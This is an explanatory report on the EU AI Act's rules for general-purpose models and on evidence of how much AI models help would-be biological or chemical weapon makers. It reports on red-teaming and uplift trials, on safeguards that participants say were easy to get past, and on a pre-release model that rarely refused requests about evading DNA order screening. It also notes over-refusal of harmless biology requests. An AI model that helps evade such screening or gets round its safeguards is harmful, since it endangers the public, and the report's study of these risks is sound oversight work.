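# Gaps in the EU AI Act: biological misuse of AI models and the case for further legislation

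## What does the EU AI Act regulate, and what would count as a gap?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, the last in August 2028. It applies to companies and public bodies, inside or outside the EU, that put AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Much of it covers fairly ordinary uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. A shorter part requires makers of the most capable AI models to look for and reduce large-scale dangers, including help with making biological weapons.

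Critics argue that gaps in the Act could allow biological misuse of AI models. People use the word "gap" for several different complaints, which have different remedies. Telling these complaints apart takes some knowledge of how the law works.

### A product-safety law with two tracks

EU product law covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements, sometimes with a check by an outside body, and puts the CE mark on it. National inspectors then monitor what is on sale and can order a product off the market. The AI Act copies this arrangement and its vocabulary. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "conformity assessment" (showing that a system meets the requirements), "notified body" (an approved outside assessor), "market surveillance authority" (the national inspector), "recall" and "CE marking".

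Most duties under the Act depend on a system or model being placed on the market, which means first supplied in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. These duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops the system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page lists two exemptions: research, development and prototyping before release, and systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

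Product law also depends on intended purpose, the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This works well for a CV-sorting program, less well for a model that can write a poem, debug code or explain a laboratory protocol, and badly when a user has a purpose the provider never considered. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but the sensitive uses on its high-risk list are judged by the purpose the provider intends.

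Partly for this reason, the Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a model is an essential component of a system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models that OpenAI built to run inside it.

The rules for AI systems depend on how the systems are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work, and scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build face-recognition databases. High-risk systems may be sold only if they meet requirements for things like risk management, logging, data quality and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas including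 education, employment and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under one of the older product laws in Annex I. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency rules, so that people can tell when they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content. According to the European Commission, all other systems remain unregulated. An estimate from when the Commission was preparing its proposal for the Act was that these would make up 85% of all AI systems.

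None of the nine banned practices concerns weapons, and none of the eight areas in Annex III is biology or laboratory work. Nearly everything in the Act that bears on biological misuse is therefore in its rules for general-purpose AI models.

Nathalie Smuha, in an introductory note to the law titled *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, points out that general-purpose models were absent from the first draft and links their later inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI. Chapter V now covers these models. It sets a lower tier of duties, mostly about documentation, for all providers of general-purpose models, and an upper tier for providers of what the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short).

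### How a model becomes a systemic-risk model

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can do many different kinds of task well, and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider releases the model, so a model that anyone can download and one behind a paid service may both qualify. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

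Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which roughly means it can spread from the model to the many products and services other companies build on it.

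Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This test is relative and sets no fixed level of danger. Under the Act, a systemic risk can come only from high-impact capabilities, and only a general-purpose model can have those. A narrow model therefore cannot pose a systemic risk in the Act's sense, however much harm someone could do with it.

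Article 51 provides the routes into the class. The European Commission's *Article 51* page carries the text as it has stood since 27 July 2026, and the conditions are these:

- The model has high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools and methods, including indicators and benchmarks.
- The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientific experts. This decision is called designation.

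Under the capability route, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training computation exceeds 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A processor performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 300 years to do that many, so developers run many thousands of processors at once. The threshold has drawn much criticism as a proxy for danger, but it is only a presumption, and a model below it can still qualify on its capabilities or by designation.

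The Commission has to weigh the criteria in Annex XIII when deciding whether to designate a model. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's copy of the chapter and its recitals, gives examples: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The provider of a designated model can later ask the Commission to reassess it.

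None of these conditions tests whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A model enters the class by being powerful or widely influential, and only then must its provider examine what harm it could do. Article 3(65) does not mention weapons either. The link to biological weapons comes in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law and guide their interpretation without creating duties themselves. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks among those that international approaches have so far identified as needing attention, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered", and mentions the development, design, acquisition and use of weapons. The concern is that people who could not have made a weapon unaided might manage it with a model's help. The recital is good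 evidence that legislators meant "public health" and "public security" in Article 3(65) to include biological weapons, but it does not specify how much help a model must give before the risk counts.

### Who supervises whom

Only the European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models and enforces their duties. It does so through the AI Office, which is not a separate agency. Article 3(47) defines the Office as a function of the Commission, and the Act's references to the Office mean the Commission. The Commission therefore decides whether to designate a model or fine its provider.

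According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission can now request information from a provider, request access to a model in order to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission calls technical "compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

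The Commission selects the members of the scientific panel for their technical knowledge. The panel advises the AI Office and, on request, national authorities. It can send the Commission an alert but cannot classify a model itself. The European AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, advises and coordinates.

Member states do most of the enforcement of the Act's rules on AI systems. Each must name at least one market surveillance authority, to check systems already on sale, and at least one notifying authority, to approve the outside assessors, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. A national inspector can pursue a company over a high-risk hiring tool, but can only ask the Commission to act if the concern is a large language model's biological knowledge.

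In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act, changed how supervision is divided between the AI Office and national authorities. Its adopted text, published on EUR-Lex, gives the AI Office sole charge of AI systems whose maker also developed the general-purpose model inside them, and of systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions apply in critical infrastructure, law enforcement and some other fields. A company that sells a chatbot running on its own model therefore usually answers to the AI Office for both. Companies that build on someone else's model mostly remain under national supervision, but they can complain to the European Commission about the model's provider through a channel that opened at the end of July (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

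### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act's rules arrive on different dates, and the Omnibus changed several of them.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; most transparency duties for systems |
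| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus would have started the high-risk rules once the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, with a maximum delay of 16 months for Annex III and 12 for Annex I. Parliament and the Council turned those maximum delays into fixed dates. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus was signed on 8 July 2026, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six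 days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. The reasons for the delay given in the recitals are that standards and guidance were late and that member states were slow to set up their authorities.

The Omnibus postponed the dates for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models, so news that the EU had "delayed the AI Act" could easily mislead anyone interested in biological risk. Providers of general-purpose models have had binding duties since August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers, including the power to fine, only in August 2026. The Commission reports that the AI Office used the year in between to collect information from providers and discuss their risk assessments with them.

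### Four kinds of gap

A term's absence from the Act does not by itself show a gap. The Act has no separate category for "AI agents", programs that carry out tasks by acting on their surroundings. But the European Commission takes the view in its published answers to common questions that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover them. A harm that still occurs does not necessarily show a gap either, since product law does not aim to eliminate all risk. The remaining possible gaps fall into four groups.

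A *scope gap* exists when the law does not cover a dangerous model or use at all. For example, a biological AI model, trained mainly on data such as protein or DNA sequences, might do one job extremely well but lack the "significant generality" that would make it a general-purpose model. Chapter V would then not apply to it, and the Commission could not designate it, because Article 51 covers only general-purpose models. Closing such a gap would normally take an amendment or a new law. The Commission may well have the power to designate a general-purpose model that falls below 10^25 FLOP, so the complaint in that case is that it has not done so, although critics sometimes treat the two cases as the same.

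A *vagueness gap* is a duty whose content is hard to determine. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* states that these providers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". A provider that trains its model to refuse dangerous questions about pathogens, and succeeds nine times out of ten, has mitigated the risk, but the sentence contains no figure or test for deciding whether it has done enough. Loose wording can be useful because a precise rule from 2024 might already be out of date, and guidelines, standards or a code of practice can add detail without a new vote in Parliament. But until that detail is added, careful and careless companies can both claim to comply.

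An *enforcement gap* exists when the law sets a clear duty but nobody enforces it. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact. Seven months after the deadline, Marcelin found only eight of the 27 contact points on the Commission's list. The list may well be out of date, and a country missing from it may still have inspectors at work. But the Omnibus gives delays in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules, so the problem was real. Further legislation would do little to close this kind of gap. Staff, money and a willingness to use existing powers would help more.

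The last group is the *deliberate exclusion*, a matter that legislators considered and chose to leave to other laws. AI in machinery is a recent example. The Omnibus exempted machines from the direct application of most of the AI Act and put them under the EU's Machinery Regulation instead. It also required the Commission to add matching safety requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, and the recitals on EUR-Lex give the wish "to avoid a legal gap" as a reason for the date. The exclusion of military and national security uses is less clearly bounded, since national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law. An exclusion leaves a gap if the other law doesn't contain the missing rule. For biological misuse, the relevant laws are the EU's rules on biotechnology and exports,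 and if they don't cover AI models, the exclusion is a scope gap.

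## How much do AI models help someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon?

Researchers call the kind of help described in Recital 110 *uplift*, meaning the added success a person gains at a harmful task by using an AI model, compared with using other available resources. A model that repeats what is already on Wikipedia gives no uplift, however alarming the answer looks. But answers containing only public facts can still give a good deal of uplift if they save a trained virologist three months.

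Researchers cannot directly test how much AI models help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so they use proxies, and the results depend heavily on which proxy they choose. On written virology questions, leading models outperform most experts and make beginners far more accurate. In the largest laboratory trial of beginners, models made no measurable difference to how many finished the work.

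### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest method is a knowledge test, in which researchers put difficult questions to a model and compare its score with that of human specialists. A prominent example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) of 2025, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting (working out why an experiment has failed) but excludes explicitly hazardous material. A high score shows that a model has the knowledge expected of a virologist, but the test involves no user and so cannot measure uplift directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives another model's VCT results, also warns that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

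In expert red-teaming, specialists try to use a model for harm and report how far they got. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its reviewers develop a catastrophic scenario with the model and score the help they received from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means no help beyond textbooks and simple web searches, 2 means the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields, and 4 means it provided insights few experts could offer. This method captures planning and judgement, which question-and-answer tests mostly miss. But the panels are small, reviewers disagree, and there is often no comparison group doing the same work without the model.

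Only a controlled trial measures uplift itself. Researchers divide people into a group with a model and a group without one, give both the same task and compare the results. The tasks have to be harmless substitutes for weapons work. Trials are also expensive, and so slow that the models are often out of date by the time the results appear.

### The laboratory trial

The most informative trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and large language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. All participants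 received safety training and 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the science.

The five tasks used a harmless virus to model the procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was whether participants completed the middle three tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were off, so blocked answers probably explain little of the result.

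Four of the 77 people with AI models finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of those rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them. The interval is this wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

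The trial's secondary results suggest that models help beginners a little. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models got there about six days sooner. The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and in 21 of these, more people succeeded with models than without. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with a model as without one, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. It still makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, at least for these models and these users.

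Records of what participants did help explain the result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more confident that a model would have helped.

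The study may overstate what a real attacker could do with a model in some respects and understate it in others. Participants received a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But they had only four hours of training in using models, 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and more skilled users might have got more out of the same software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

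### Tests on a computer

Results on written and computer-based tasks are very different. When the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) appeared in 2025, the leading model outperformed 94% of the expert virologists who took it, even on questions within their own specialties. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. The two models before it scored 0.55 and 0.59. The differences between the three models are too small to mean much, since rewriting the software that runs the test changed the earlier models' scores by 0.03 or 0.04. Models have scored well above the expert average for more than a year, so it is no longer very useful as a benchmark.

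In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available.

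That interval is far from 1, which is strong evidence of an effect on this sort of task. The comparison with experts is less reliable, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, whereas the novices had ample time. The sample was also uneven. Ten people without a scientific background did all the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, while 47 people with scientific and programming experience typically did one long exercise each. A few participants found some questions from two of the sets online.

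Two of the study's other findings may matter more for policy. Models working alone often outscored novices using the same models, so the novices weren't using them as well as they could, and people could get better at this without any advance in AI. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both beneficial and harmful uses ("dual-use" information).

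The two studies suggest that mid-2025 models removed much of the difficulty of knowing what to do, but much less of the difficulty of doing it. The gap between 1.4 and 4.16 is not an exact measure of that difference, because the studies also differ in many other ways.

Trials with trained people have given mixed results. In January 2024, OpenAI reported a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists holding doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised their accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked graduate-trained biologists to predict the consequences of a biological threat that was not yet public. Ten of them used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they were not significantly more or less accurate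 than people using web search. In 2026, Anthropic reported a significant gain in trials of a much newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, with 33 participants. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of the resulting plans was fully workable.

These trials used different tasks and scoring, and Esvelt's was tiny, so they do not establish a trend. But the significant result came from the newest model, which is consistent with growing uplift for trained people.

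### What developers report about newer models

The novice studies tested models that are now several generations old. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were among the most capable models in the summer of 2025, and the current leaders include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Most public information about the newer models' biological abilities comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a release. These reports rely on computer tests and expert opinion and include no laboratory trials with novices.

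Anthropic uses two thresholds, each covering both chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

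Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached the CB-1 threshold. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed this threshold and describes its choice as conservative. The protections include real-time classifiers, controls on who can be exempted from them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against model theft. With these in place, Anthropic judges the remaining catastrophic risk to be low but "still not negligible".

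CB-2 is the closer call. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of it but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company also thought that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is probably the strongest statement of present danger in the evidence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in playing the danger down, though it may also have one in advertising how powerful its product is.

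The September tests of Mythos 5.1 help explain why Anthropic still does not classify the model as CB-2. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology design exercises, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On an RNA sequence prediction and design task, it matched the best of 57 human participants from the top of the American job market. Yet the biologists on the red team gave it a median uplift score of only 2 out of 4. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, presented over-optimistic plans and made errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch. Staff with scientific training but without the experts' specialist background produced plans that reviewers rated marginally feasible.

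One exercise bears more directly on whether a model can replace a specialist. Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group gave five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were not. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably distinguish their plans from the others. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise could not test this because every team had the model.

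*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November system card on a similar exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The company again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed it.

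Anthropic sells this model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is open to all users, while Mythos 5.2 has looser ones and organisations doing beneficial biomedical work can apply for it. Such safeguards also hinder ordinary science. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests had been harmless. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

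On OpenAI's scale, "High" roughly means that a model could give meaningful help to a novice making a known biological or chemical threat, and "Critical" is the level above. The company rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Some of OpenAI's newer tests cover more than help for novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis, and another that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can carry out on its own.

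SecureBio, an outside group, tested the same model before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biology. More worryingly, an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading the checks that companies make on DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. A rating such as High describes what a model could do, but the risk to the public depends on whether its safeguards work.

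In November 2025, Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro, a generation before today's Gemini 4, had not reached the company's first threshold for CBRN uplift. Google found the model's information accurate and occasionally useful, but generally too incomplete to be much help to an attacker with low or medium resources.

These ratings can be precautions rather than findings that a model is dangerous. When OpenAI first applied the High safeguards, to its ChatGPT agent in 2025, it said in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio with contributions from about 100 experts, describes the same reasoning at several companies. They strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according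 to AAP's summary, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Failing to rule out such help is much weaker evidence of danger than finding it, but it is still uncomfortable, given that the companies had every opportunity to rule it out.

Outsiders have few ways to check how much a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for relying on very few experts and for having no third-party assessment of the risk. It calls for larger human trials and new tests developed with outside groups.

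### Why experts disagree

The dispute about uplift began before most of these results existed. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, reviewed the available research. It found many of the studies speculative or weak in method, and concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate biological risk. Earlier that year, a red-team study by the research institute RAND had found no significant difference between attack plans written with language models and those written with the internet alone.

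Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey reached the opposite conclusion in June 2025, in *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argued that safety assessments had underestimated the danger by assuming that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through hands-on practice and struggle to put into words. They pointed to people without formal training who had carried out difficult technical projects, and reported that three models from 2024 could accurately describe the steps for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

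Hong and colleagues' trial has since tested the difference between describing an experiment correctly and completing it, and the results partly support each side. Growing cells is a standard example of a tacit skill, yet more than half of the beginners managed it using only the internet. This supports Brent and McKelvey's claim that people can learn such skills without a teacher, but it doesn't show that AI was responsible, since the beginners learned much of what they needed from videos. If tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than experts believed, the overall danger is greater, but AI's share of it may be smaller. Very few people completed the whole core sequence, with or without a model, which is closer to what sceptics would expect.

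Materials are another point of dispute. A model can suggest what to buy but can't supply it, and some sellers check their customers or orders. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA orders that get past such checks and still work. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. The company doubts that the test is a good measure of whether the designs would work in reality, and it intends to drop the test.

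Much of the remaining disagreement is about how small improvements add up. An attack needs several things to go right: choosing an agent, getting the materials, producing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. If every step is necessary, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a beginner has a 20% chance of success at each of five steps. The chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100. If a model multiplies the chance at each step by 1.4, the pooled estimate from the laboratory trial, each step rises to 28% and the chance of completing all five rises to about 1 in 580, a more than fivefold increase. People who worry about uplift often have something like this in mind when they say that a model can be dangerous without being brilliant at anything.

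The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. A model may help with some steps and not others. If one of the five steps is obtaining a restricted material, and the model can't help with that, the overall gain falls from 5.4 times to 3.8. If the person can't obtain the material at all, the chance of success stays at zero, even if the model helps with every other step. The steps are also not independent, since an unnoticed mistake in an early step can ruin a later one. In the laboratory trial, people with models got further along the sequence than people without them but did not complete it more often. The interval around the 1.4 estimate is also wide enough to include no gain, and this uncertainty compounds over the five steps.

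The same formula suggests that the usual focus on beginners may be misplaced. A trained biologist might have a 90% chance of completing each of four steps but only a 10% chance at the fifth, which lies outside their field. Their overall chance would be about 7%. If a model raised their chance at the fifth step to 50%, their overall chance would rise to about 33%. This relative gain is similar to the beginner's, but it makes the biologist a serious threat while leaving the beginner with almost no chance.

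The numbers are invented, but the biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 said it could fill gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. They also found that experienced users catch more of its mistakes. There are far fewer trained biologists than beginners, and very few people in either group want to kill anyone. No uplift study addresses how many would try, and that number matters as much to the total risk as anything in the formula.

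### Chemical weapons

Almost all of this evidence concerns biology. Chemical weapons differ from biological ones in ways that affect how much a model can help an attacker, though companies and lawmakers routinely group the two together. A chemical agent doesn't reproduce or spread from person to person, so the harm depends on how much an attacker can make and disperse. Buying materials and producing the agent in quantity are therefore likely to be larger obstacles than they are for an infectious agent, and written advice does less to remove them. But an attack with a modest amount of a chemical agent may need less specialised skill than one with a virus.

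There is little data on which consideration matters more. Neither of the two main novice studies included a chemical weapons task. Anthropic's automated tests of Mythos 5.1 for this category all concerned viruses, DNA or RNA. The chemistry evidence in the model's system card consists mainly of the opinions of three experts. Two rated the model's help as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0 out of 4. Three reviewers are too few to tell whether the third score reflects the model's actual usefulness, bad luck or an unusually demanding reviewer.

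Other system cards also cover biological risk more thoroughly than chemical risk. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has about one page on chemical risk evaluations and nine on biological ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a chapter on "Biological and Chemical Capabilities", but the headings for the tests behind its High and Critical thresholds mention only biological capabilities. Most of the published evidence behind developers' ratings for "chemical and biological" risk is about biology.

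## What must providers of covered models do about biological and chemical risk?

Before EU law required it, the large AI companies were already testing whether their models could help people make weapons, and each designed its own tests. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can do so. Under the Act and the Code, a provider must look for biological and chemical risk and justify releasing its model, but it still chooses most of the tests and decides how much risk is acceptable.

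### The four duties in Article 55

Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that arise from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure, since a thief could run a stolen model without its usual filters.

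Article 55 does not mention weapons, so it applies to biological and chemical risk through the definition of systemic risk and Recital 110. It requires providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (RGPD, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). Biological testing is advancing, but standardised protocols for it hardly exist yet. Anthropic and OpenAI use different tests and different danger levels, and nobody has established how one company's levels correspond to the other's.

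### A new model under the Code of Practice

The European Commission published the *Code of Practice* (2025) about three weeks before the duties took effect. Its Safety and Security chapter turns Article 55 into ten commitments. Independent experts drafted the chapter in working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake.

When a company that has signed the Code notifies the Commission that a language model it is training will exceed 10^25 FLOP, it has four weeks to approve a safety framework, a document explaining how it manages systemic risk. It must also approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model. The framework sets out the company's risk tiers and the safeguards that each would require. It includes a forecast of when the company's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It also specifies when the company will run quick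 tests during development, such as after a certain amount of training.

The company then identifies the systemic risks that its model could pose. It has some discretion, but the list must always include CBRN, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Appendix 1.4 defines the CBRN risk as enabling attacks or accidents, which includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the harm they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. The company therefore has to consider both a beginner trying to make a known agent and a trained team trying to make something worse. It writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, but the Code does not specify how many or how detailed they should be.

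The Code is most detailed on evaluation. Tests must be at least state of the art, and the examples include question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies. Testers need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. They also need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions can appear less capable than it is. They must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. This matters in biology, where Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using the same models.

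Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than a suitable reference model or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's procedure, as long as there is no good reason to think its risk is unacceptable. A public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days may be enough of a search.

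Outside evaluators often get little time and limited access and information, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They add that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The Code does say that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran from June to August, so a company that allowed only 20 business days could not repeat it.

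The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and may express the estimate as a label such as "moderate". It then applies the tiers in its framework. For CBRN risk, these must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company also needs a safety margin, in case its tests missed something or users find ways around its safeguards. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it must add protections, restrict the release or hold the model back, and then assess the risk again.

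Safeguards must withstand people who are trying to defeat them. The Code gives examples, such as removing dangerous material from the training data and limiting access to vetted users, but does not require any particular safeguard. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that companies' own frameworks list general safeguards without specifying which ones suit biological risks.

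Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains in detail why the company considers the risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company may redact it only where national security law requires. That exception could apply to weapons testing, some of which may involve classified material.

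The Code does not require the company to wait for the AI Office to reply to its Model Report before releasing the model, but the Office can ask questions or use its enforcement powers.

| What the AI Office receives | When |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company's final approval |
| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report |
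| Updated Model Report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health |
| Final incident report | Within 60 days of resolving the incident |

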